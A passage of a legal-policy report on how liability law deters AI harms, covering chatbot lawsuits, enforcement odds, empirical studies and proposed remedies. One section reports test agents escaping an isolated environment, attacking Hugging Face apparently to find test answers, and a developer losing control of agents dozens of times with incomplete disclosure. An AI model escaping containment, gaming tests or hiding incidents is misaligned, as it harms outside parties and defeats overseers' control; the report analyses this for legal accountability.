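The tort figures are old. A national survey for the RAND Corporation, published in 1991 by Deborah Hensler and colleagues, found that about one in ten Americans injured in accidents tried to claim from anyone, and that road accident victims did so far more often than others. A US Bureau of Justice Statistics study of civil trials in state courts in 2005 found that plaintiffs won about a fifth of non-asbestos product liability trials, with a median award of around $500,000. Most suits settle before trial, so that win rate does not show how often claimants are paid. If half of claimants receive something, which is a guess, about 5% of injuries lead to payment. The chance is probably higher today for a teenager's death after months of recorded conversation with a chatbot, because law firms are looking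 for such cases, but nobody knows how many deaths chatbots have contributed to.

Consumer protection law has no usable enforcement rate. The Federal Trade Commission's database received about 6.5 million reports in 2024, but most concerned fraud and identity theft, so they are little help in measuring harm from unsafe AI. Whether a company faces enforcement probably depends most on how well known it is. Meta eventually faced 51 attorneys general and a settlement worth roughly a month of its revenue, while an obscure tenant-screening firm may never face any attorney general.

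No court appears to have convicted a developer over what its AI system wrote or did, so the chance of criminal punishment looks close to zero. Harsh sentences may not make up for that. Becker cites a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the sentence.

| Route | Best figure for the chance | Sum when it happens | Quality of the estimate |
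|---|---|---|---|
| Tort | About 5% per injury, partly a guess | Median around $500,000 at trial in 2005; $243 million against Tesla | Weak: old, and not about AI |
| Anti-discrimination | About 15% per charge | About $39,500 per person; capped at $300,000 in many cases | Fair for those who complain, weak for rejected applicants |
| Data protection | 1.3% per case | Often small; above €1 billion at the top | Fair as a count, weak for large developers |
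| Consumer protection | Unknown; high for famous firms | Often nothing for a first federal violation; billions from the states | Very weak |
| Criminal | Close to zero so far | Fines, prison, stigma | Very weak |

### How long each case took

| Case | Started | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suit, October 2024 | Settlement in principle, January 2026 | 15 |
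| States v. Meta | Suit, October 2023 | Settlement, August 2026 | 34 |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI | Investigation, March 2023 | Fine in November 2024; annulled March 2026 | 36 |
| Canada's ChatGPT investigation | April 2023 | Findings without a fine, May 2026 | 37 |
| Mobley v. Workday | Suit, February 2023 | Pending in December 2026 | 45 so far |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Crash, April 2019 | Verdict, August 2025 | 75 |

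Delay reduces the expected payment less than the chance of escaping liability does. A sum due in 37 months is still worth about 75% of its face value to a firm that earns 10% a year, whereas a 5% chance of liability cuts the expected payment by 95%. Delay matters more for a start-up whose investors expect 30% a year, because the same sum is then worth about 45% of its face value and the company may not exist when the judgment comes.

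The greater problem with delay is that an order about a particular system may arrive two or three generations late. The Canadian findings, for example, concerned models that OpenAI had already retired. The legal rules that most influence a developer are therefore those it can foresee while building its next system. Emergency orders, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, are an exception because they can take effect while a system is still in use.

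### What firms changed, and when

Firms have changed their products well before any judgment. When Garcia's suit became public in October 2024, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line, and changes to reduce sensitive content for minors. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. On October 29, 2025, it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. That was probably expensive, because open-ended chat was the product's main feature.

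OpenAI moved faster after the Raine family sued it on August 26, 2025. A week later it promised parental controls, and in mid-September it announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that would use an automatic age estimate to decide who gets it. It released the parental controls on September 29. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in September that he was "encouraged" by what the company had done since the suit.

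The timing is consistent with lawsuits having caused these changes, but several other pressures arrived in the same weeks. Before Character.AI's decision of October 29, the FTC demanded information from chatbot companies (September 11), parents testified in the Senate (September 16), California passed a statute on companion chatbots (October 13) and two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors (October 28). Character.AI's announcement cited press reports and questions from regulators. The California statute cannot fully explain the decision, since it requires warnings, reminders to take breaks and limits on sexual content for minors, but not an end to open-ended chat.

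OpenAI had a further reason to please Bonta. He and Delaware's attorney general were then reviewing its plan to restructure its for-profit business, and they could have gone to court to stop it. They had that power because OpenAI began as a charity, not because of any of the five laws. In October 2025, both agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted safety conditions.

Press coverage alone can change what firms do. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. About two weeks later, though no court had ruled on the guidelines, Meta said it would train the chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or suicide with teenagers. Such coverage tells parents about a risk they could not see before. According to Shavell's survey of accident law, if buyers can observe how risky each firm's product is,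 they pay less for a dangerous one, and firms take proper care even without liability. But this pressure comes only from customers, so it does little for victims who were not customers, such as Suzanne Adams.

The deterrent effect of lawsuits is hard to separate from that of press coverage, because journalists often report on a family's complaint. A suit can therefore deter far more than the expected award alone would.

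OpenAI's handling of training data is a stronger test of the formula. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company significantly limited the personal and sensitive information it uses to train new models. OpenAI made this change even though the federal commissioner cannot impose fines, which made the expected federal penalty zero. European law may be part of the explanation, because the same practices exposed OpenAI to fines of up to 4% of turnover there, and Italy had already restricted the service once. A developer that trains one model for the whole world has reason to satisfy its strictest regulator. The threat of losing a market may also deter more than any fine.

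Voluntary changes can be partial or temporary. Parental controls help only if a parent sets them up, and most of the changes protect minors, although several of the people whose deaths led to lawsuits were adults. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raine suit, Altman said that OpenAI would relax some of the restrictions it had adopted out of concern for users' mental health. In February 2026 the company withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in several suits, from ChatGPT, but it gave low use as the reason.

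### Does liability make products safer or stop people making them?

No published study has measured the effect of liability on AI safety, so the evidence comes from other industries. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using their spending on product liability insurance to measure their exposure. At low and moderate levels of exposure, firms with higher liability costs spent more on product research. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. At very high levels, firms with higher liability costs spent less. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as expected if firms were responding to claims about defective design. The study measured research and new products rather than injuries, so it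 shows that firms redesigned products but not whether the new designs were safer.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by Galasso and Luo, compared American states before and after legislatures limited what injured patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. Patents on medical devices fell by about 14%, with the largest drop in the fields where doctors were most likely to face a malpractice claim. Apparently doctors who feared lawsuits had been buying devices that made treatment safer, so weaker liability reduced demand for them. Something similar could happen with tools for testing AI systems, since deployers have more reason to buy them if they are liable for the results.

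Their second study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), shows how liability risk can drive suppliers out of a market. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants containing Teflon from DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt around 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, a market that had brought them little revenue. Patents on implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected the suppliers by statute. The developer of a general-purpose model that a start-up builds into a medical product is in a position like DuPont's. If courts held it responsible for everything its customers build, it might refuse to serve the riskiest uses, including some of the most valuable. The comparison is weaker when the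 model itself is faulty, because DuPont's Teflon was sound as a raw material.

In another paper, Galasso and Luo examined what happened after newspapers reported in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients excessive doses of radiation. Patents on ways to reduce the dose rose compared with other technologies, and so did the number of new products cleared by the American regulator. They attribute this to a change in how hospitals and patients saw the risk. This supports the view that publicity alone could explain some of what the chatbot companies did.

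Studies disagree about whether limiting tort liability leads to more injuries. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries to hospital patients became more common in five American states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 than in states without new caps. Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) compared states between 1981 and 2000 and estimated that most limits on liability were followed by fewer accidental deaths outside road traffic, thousands fewer in total. This may be because cheaper medicines and safety equipment saved more people than the lost deterrence harmed. The hospital study is more convincing because it follows specific injuries that the defendants could have prevented, but its findings may not apply to AI developers because most of them have very little experience of being sued, while hospitals have a lot.

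The effects of privacy law are a little better documented. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites around the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the number of outside technology companies that the sites used for EU visitors fell by 15%. By the end of the year the overall drop had disappeared, though it lasted in advertising technology, the category that regulators were examining most closely. The most likely explanation is that firms prepared for strict enforcement, saw little of it and went back to their old practices, except where they still expected regulators to act. The law also had drawbacks. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave and halved the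 arrival of new ones.

Evidence on fines is thinner. Ford and colleagues (2023) examined about two dozen GDPR fines on listed companies and found that share prices fell by around 1% on average in the three days after the announcement. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $10 billion, far more than any GDPR fine to date. The average is uncertain with so few cases, and a fall can reflect news about the underlying breach rather than the fine. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. Their work becomes more important when regulators are strict, which may bias their answers. If the second figure is even roughly right, a published fine on one AI developer also deters its competitors, an effect the formula leaves out.

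## AI agents that escape testing, and harms without an individual victim

Fines and damages can deter a firm only if somebody can bring a case against it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are programs that use a model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction. It lost control of the agents, and they broke into another company's systems. That company suffered fairly little harm, and the greater concern was what such agents might do next time, and to whom.

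### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. City & State PA (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents reached the internet anyway. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises allegations that about 700 of them attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

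OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and called it unprecedented. In a report on August 26, it acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed their isolation controls and compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, but Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers.

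### What the five routes offer

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence. Duty would be easier to prove than in the Florida State University cases, because the agents were OpenAI's own and no criminal's act came between the company and the harm. To show breach, Hugging Face could draw on the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that agents had already escaped and misused other firms' resources in the weeks before the attack, and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs.

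Damage is the weak element of a negligence claim, because investigating and cleaning up after an intrusion costs money but may not break anything, and California courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial loss. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused them to businesses that had lost income when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if it could show that the agents had damaged its data or servers. It could also argue for strict liability, on the ground that running hacking agents is as dangerous as using explosives or keeping wild animals, for which American courts already impose it. No court appears to have accepted that argument for AI. Strict product liability would not help, since OpenAI had not sold the experimental agents to anyone.

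If any of the five datasets contained personal data, the duty to report the breach fell mainly on the victims of the attack. Under the GDPR, a host that stores data for its customers must tell them about a breach, and the customers must normally notify their regulator within 72 hours. California's breach statute also puts the duty on the businesses that own or hold the data. OpenAI could be liable for holding the data, because an organisation whose agents copy personal data needs a lawful basis for having it. In August a coalition of attorneys general told Sam Altman in a letter that OpenAI might have violated data privacy statutes as well as consumer law.

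A human hacker who did what the agents did would risk prison. The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Nobody appears to have alleged that an OpenAI employee meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Canada's rule for combining several employees' negligence would not help prosecutors either, because the Canadian hacking offence requires fraudulent conduct.

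The defence based on intent weakens with each escape. An employee who knows that the agents will almost certainly attack outsiders, and runs the test anyway, is hard to tell apart from someone who intends the attack. The phrase "ignored or missed" leaves the state of mind unclear, since ignoring a warning may be reckless while missing one is only careless. Victims can also sue under the same statute, but it expressly excludes claims over the negligent design of software.

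Anti-discrimination law does not apply at all, because the agents did not single out any protected group.

Consumer protection law usually depends on something a firm sold or advertised. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", but the company was still testing it and nobody had bought it. Suing over false assurances partly avoids this problem. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. If that was untrue, a state can challenge the statements without proving that they caused the attack. The statements would help Hugging Face much less, because it would probably have to show that it had relied on them.

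### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, a test close to the FTC's for deception. California courts disagree on how to define unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy the legislature has already adopted. The statute covers business practices in general, so the fact that OpenAI had not sold the models it was testing matters less than it would under most states' consumer laws.

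To establish a public nuisance, the state must prove that OpenAI created or helped to create a condition that interferes with a right of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial, and it must be unreasonable, meaning that its harm outweighs its social value. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the condition or pay for its removal. Since the attack on Hugging Face is over, Bonta has to show a continuing danger. He points to later discoveries of similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases of health information, and argues that any computer connected to the internet is at risk. The hardest question in the case is probably whether a risk of future attacks itself interferes with a public right.

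His most striking claim is that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total depends heavily on what counts as losing control. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) summarises a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, most of which had caused no known harm outside the companies. The gap between 80 and 27 supports the deception claim more strongly than either number supports the claim that the agents are dangerous.

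Bonta wants the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, pay restitution and give up any profits from the violations. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the judge counted each of 80 escapes as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000. The deception claim could produce far more, since in 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting its marketing communications about pelvic mesh implants as violations. Giving up profits could also be expensive, but the judge would first have to decide which profits came from unsafe testing.

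The orders might matter most. After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, and a judge could turn those promises into duties that the state can enforce.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI cites the technical report it published, a separate independent report it commissioned, and a new framework for disclosing such incidents. The fact that other firms have the same problem may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it does not excuse the harm, just as a factory cannot excuse polluting a river because factories upstream pollute it too.

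The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Without the records he subpoenaed, he can prove little about the incidents that OpenAI has not described itself.

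### How public nuisance fared against paint, opioids and social media

Public nuisance law first dealt with blocked roads and polluted rivers. Since about 2000, American states and cities have also used it to sue manufacturers and sellers, with mixed results.

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island v. lead paint makers | Jury verdict overturned, 2008 | The companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children |
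| California counties and cities v. lead paint makers | Liability upheld, 2017; settled for $305 million, 2019 | The companies had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger |
| Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson (opioids) | $465 million award overturned, 2021 | Nuisance law does not cover making and selling a lawful product |
| San Francisco v. Walgreens (opioids) | Liability found, 2022; settled for $230 million, 2023 | The pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks |
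| Ohio counties v. pharmacies (opioids) | Claim rejected by the state's highest court, 2024 | The state's product liability statute had replaced such claims |

OpenAI is in a worse position than the companies that won their nuisance cases. Rhode Island's paint makers had sold their product decades earlier, and Johnson & Johnson could not control what doctors and patients did with its drugs. OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems when they attacked. That is much closer to a factory letting chemicals escape, which nuisance law has long covered. California's paint ruling also required proof that the companies knew of the hazard, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

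OpenAI's best answer is that paint and opioids had injured many people before anyone sued, whereas its agents have so far injured few. New Mexico's nuisance award against Meta in August 2026 also rested on past harm. Even successful suits can be slow, as in the California paint case, which began in 2000 and brought in money 19 years later.

### Asking a judge to halt development

Florida had already gone further than California. On September 28, 2026, in the lawsuit it had filed in June, the state asked a Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI before any trial. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state's main requests are that OpenAI stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. The state also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person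 language.

Florida's request to halt development rests on public nuisance. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report, quotes the state calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". Florida's more careful argument is that the defendants have publicly endorsed limits, so they can hardly object to an order imposing them. The state cites an open letter in which 1,300 AI employees called for enforced slowdowns if necessary, and Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board that month and said there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

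That argument is not enough for Florida, because a company can consistently support a slowdown that also binds all its competitors and oppose one that binds only itself. OpenAI told Axios that it wants policies for the whole industry. Florida judges normally grant a temporary injunction only if the state is likely to win at trial and the public faces harm that a later judgment could not repair. The evidence of harm is serious, but a Florida judge would have to supervise research carried out mostly in California and decide which guardrails are good enough. The request about minors is much easier to grant, because the judge can define it in a sentence and it concerns people in Florida. The only ruling reported so far, which returned the suit to state court two weeks before the motion, did not concern the merits.

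Four nonprofit groups made a broader request when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on November 12. The groups are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Suing the companies together avoids the complaint that one is being singled out. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from conducting research into such systems on their own.

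The nonprofits rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta. They accuse the companies of five unlawful practices, including trying to build superintelligence and using AI to improve AI, and quote the executives' warnings. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

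The nonprofits face two obstacles that the attorney general does not face in the same way. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits may well meet that test, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, that an organisation can do so by spending staff time to counter the practice. California judges can also decline unfair competition claims that would require them to set complex economic policy. Deciding how capable AI should become looks like a question of that kind, and no existing statute plainly forbids building superintelligence. The suit will probably fail on that point, though it could still force the companies to explain in court why their executives' warnings do not count against them.

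### When the harm is too large for damages

Shavell pointed out that the part of an award a firm cannot pay adds nothing to deterrence. In the disasters that Florida and the nonprofits describe, no developer could pay more than a small fraction of the loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's tests carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment is only $10 million a year, even if every victim sued and won. A precaution that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would cut the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected payment by only $5 million, so liability alone gives the developer no reason to take it. If the disaster destroyed the courts or killed nearly everyone, the expected payment would be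 zero however rich the developer was.

The people who run AI companies have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since they would suffer in it too. But their company keeps the profit from a risky test and bears only a small part of the risk, so its managers may accept more danger than the public would.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues that courts cannot make a developer pay after a catastrophe. They should therefore make it pay for the risk of one when a smaller failure of the same kind comes to court. The victim of the smaller failure would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, which would reflect the harm that the developer's conduct risked and that it could never have paid for. Weil would drop the usual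 requirement of malice for these damages, apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI, and require developers to carry insurance.

In the example above, the developer could not pay for $990 million of the expected harm each year. If the same tests lead to about ten smaller incidents a year that end in a judgment, each judgment should include $99 million in punitive damages. A precaution that halved both kinds of failure would now save the developer about $495 million a year, so it would spend the $100 million. The attack on Hugging Face comes close to the case Weil has in mind, because the same failure, agents escaping from a test and attacking outsiders, could cause a disaster.

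The size of the award depends on a probability that nobody knows. At a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, the award in the example would be just under $1 million, and at 1 in 100 it would be $9.9 billion. Juries would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by at least that much. Weil's supporters can fairly reply that awarding nothing also assumes a probability, zero, which almost no expert defends.

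American constitutional law is a further problem, because $99 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation is far above the single-digit ratios that courts normally allow. In 2007 the Supreme Court also ruled, in a smoker's case against Philip Morris, that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Weil has one good precedent, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm had it succeeded. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants punitive damages to cover developers that have not.

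Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), see tort as a complement to regulation, not a substitute, partly because judges and juries lack technical expertise. Punitive damages also work only if smaller failures happen before the large one and their victims sue. Hugging Face might prefer to settle quietly with a company that shapes its market, and then no jury would calculate the punitive award.

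The most serious objection to Weil's proposal may be that it gives developers an incentive to hide incidents. OpenAI published its account of the July attack, and California is now using the incident against it. If every admitted escape could cost $99 million, a developer would have a strong reason to define "losing control" narrowly and to hide escapes that outsiders had not noticed. The proposal would therefore work much better alongside a duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment larger than the damages a firm could avoid by hiding an incident.

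Members of Congress are considering a simpler rule in a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The computer-crime statute does not cover such actions because no human intended them. If the final text applied regardless of fault, Hugging Face could recover its costs by proving that OpenAI's agents had caused them. It would not have to show what a careful laboratory would have done, or rely on OpenAI to disclose its test records. Users such as Adam Raine are probably not third parties, so their families would still need ordinary tort law.

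The liability clause would not solve the problem of scale, because a firm that cannot pay $10 trillion under tort law cannot pay it under a statute either. To address scale, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

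## Whether one body of law should lead

The SAFE AI Act would create a new claim against developers without saying how it should rank against existing claims. Legal scholars have argued about that ranking for years. Some want one existing body of law to lead, so that regulators and legislators would rely on it first and strengthen it before the others. Others think existing law as a whole is enough, while a third group thinks no existing law is adequate.

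### Consumer protection in the lead

Selbst and Barocas (2023) argue in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* that the Federal Trade Commission should treat discriminatory AI as an unfair practice. Civil rights statutes cover only certain decisions, such as hiring, lending and renting, and certain decision-makers. *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) describes their example of a phone whose face recognition works worse for some demographic groups. Those statutes may give the phone's owner no claim, because she hasn't been refused something like a job or a loan, but the FTC could act against the manufacturer. The FTC could also act directly against the vendor of a hiring tool, whereas Derek Mobley needed about 17 months to persuade a judge that civil rights statutes might cover Workday, which is such a vendor.

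The FTC needs to show only that an injury is likely, but private plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete one. That requirement excluded most of the plaintiffs in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked the matches on their files. A class of 8,185 people sued. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for the inaccurate alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in its files.

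Unfairness is a different test from disparate impact, though, and sometimes a weaker one. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) applied both to the same simulated lending model and found that the results can differ. Suppose a bank's new model approves 500 more applicants than the old one but widens the approval gap between Black and white applicants. Under disparate impact, the rejected applicants can win by showing that another model would serve the bank equally well with a smaller gap. Under the unfairness test, the bank can count the 500 extra approvals as a benefit and argue that the rejected applicants avoided any injury by borrowing elsewhere. Selbst and Barocas reply that the FTC should ask whether the discriminatory feature is strictly necessary for the benefit, which would bring the two tests closer together.

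State consumer statutes could fill in for the FTC, but they have large gaps. According to Gillis and colleagues, 21 states exempt insurance companies and seven exclude most lenders, so in those states an insurer's or a bank's scoring model may not be covered at all.

The FTC Act's greatest weakness is political control. In 2022 the FTC sued Passport, a car dealership group, for allegedly charging Black and Latino customers higher borrowing costs. The Regulatory Review's *Fighting Discrimination from Unfair Algorithms* (2023) explains that the agency pleaded unfairness alongside federal credit discrimination law. Four years after the suit, the agency proposed using the same statute in nearly the opposite direction. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's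 output to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. A firm that corrected its model for bias could therefore face the power that Selbst and Barocas wanted to use against firms that did not. Federal enforcement of disparate impact has collapsed too, but Mobley could continue without the government, whereas only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act.

### Joining data protection to anti-discrimination law

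Philipp Hacker's *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposes combining data protection and discrimination law. People in the EU whom an algorithm treats unfairly often have a discrimination claim but no evidence for it. Data protection authorities can demand records and audit systems, but they do not specialise in discrimination. Hacker would use their audits, and the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky processing, to examine how the system works. Discrimination law would then determine whether the result was lawful.

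The Dutch benefits scandal supports letting data protection law lead, since the data protection authority established how the tax authority had used nationality, which parents could not have done themselves. But the GDPR also restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, which a firm may need to test whether its model discriminates. The EU's AI Act partly solves this by letting providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

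An audit alone would not settle a discrimination case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found that European discrimination law depends too much on context and judges' interpretation for a program to apply it. An auditor could report that a tool rejects twice as many women as men, but a judge would still have to decide which applicants to compare and whether the employer had a good enough reason.

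### General law or special rules

The law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general principles such as negligence and fraud. His best example is elevators. Courts decided early accident cases by asking whether the owner or builder had taken reasonable care, while legislatures passed detailed rules that aged badly, including a New York law that stopped women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. He adds that large companies tend to shape the special rules meant to restrain them.

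His own footnotes contain a good counterexample. In 1895 a Wisconsin court dismissed an injury claim against an elevator manufacturer because the victim had no contract with it. American courts began to abandon that rule generally only after a New York court ruled against the carmaker Buick in 1916. Judges did adapt the general law, but for two decades after the Wisconsin case it often protected firms from liability for dangerous products they had designed.

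Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also thinks tort law is flexible enough. One doctrine she would revive is market share liability, which California's Supreme Court created in 1980 for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Because the women could not identify which manufacturer had made the drug, each manufacturer had to pay in proportion to its share of the market. The doctrine might help the victim of a fake image that any of several similar programs could have made, but not the Raines, who know which chatbot Adam used and have to prove that it caused his death. Lior also expects insurers to push firms towards safer conduct, but the AI exclusions of 2026 have weakened that argument.

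Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, is wary of special rules for a different reason. Legislators have mostly chosen risk regulation, which makes firms assess and reduce dangers in advance. It usually gives injured people neither compensation nor a hearing, and it lacks the feedback that comes from lawsuits over dangers nobody had listed. It also tends to assume that a system will be used once its problems are fixed. Kaminski accepts that tort law would miss many AI harms, particularly invasions of privacy, and that risk rules need not abolish anyone's right to sue.

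In practice, lawmakers have tended to leave out compensation. The EU kept its AI Act but withdrew the liability directive meant to accompany it. Colorado's 2024 statute gave victims no right to sue. It did require impact assessments and risk-management programmes, but the 2026 replacement requires neither, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, finds gaps in American, European and Japanese law. She focuses on small losses of privacy, autonomy, equality and safety that nobody notices until they have accumulated across millions of people. She proposes impact assessments that count cumulative harm, individual rights over algorithmic systems, and duties to disclose their use. Existing law is better at adding up small harms than she suggests, since the unfairness test and Illinois's fixed damages both do it. The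 harder problem is that victims do not know they have been harmed. Disclosure is therefore her most useful proposal, and it would help claimants under every body of law without putting one of them first.

### Whether the choice makes a difference

On one view, it hardly matters which body of law leads, because firms cannot choose which laws apply to them. Florida pleaded consumer, negligence, product liability and nuisance claims over one set of facts about ChatGPT. A developer that introduces reliable age checks reduces its exposure to all of these claims and to European data protection fines.

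When several laws cover the same harm, abolishing one still leaves a developer with reason to take cheap precautions but can remove the reason to take expensive ones. Suppose a fault exposes a developer to expected costs of $180,000 a year under consumer law, $90,000 in tort and $60,000 under data protection law, or $330,000 in total. The developer will pay $300,000 a year for tests that remove the fault. If legislators abolish the data protection claims, the total falls to $270,000 and the tests cost more than they save, even though two other laws still cover the harm. If the tests cost $100,000, they would be worth buying even after the loss of any one of the three routes.

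The choice matters more for victims, because each route would offer Rosa something different. Data protection law would get her file corrected, tort law would let her sue, and consumer law would leave an attorney general to decide whether to act. The routes can also conflict. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, notes that under the FTC's proposed statement, complying with a state's bias rule is no defence to a federal deception charge.

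### Double punishment in the EU

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing a person or company twice for the same offence. This rule can apply to a regulator's fine if the fine is severe and meant to punish. In 2016 Italy's competition authority used consumer law to fine Volkswagen €5 million over its emissions-cheating software. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, and that fine became final while Volkswagen was still challenging the Italian one. In September 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that Italy could not uphold its fine if both cases concerned identical facts, even though Italy had acted first.

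A second punishment is still possible on certain conditions, which the court set out in 2022 in a case about the Belgian postal company bpost:

- The law provides for both proceedings, in clear rules that let a firm foresee them.
- The two laws pursue different legitimate aims.
- The authorities coordinate and act close together in time.
- The penalties together are proportionate to the seriousness of the offence.

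The Italian and German authorities had not coordinated, so Italy could not rely on this exception.

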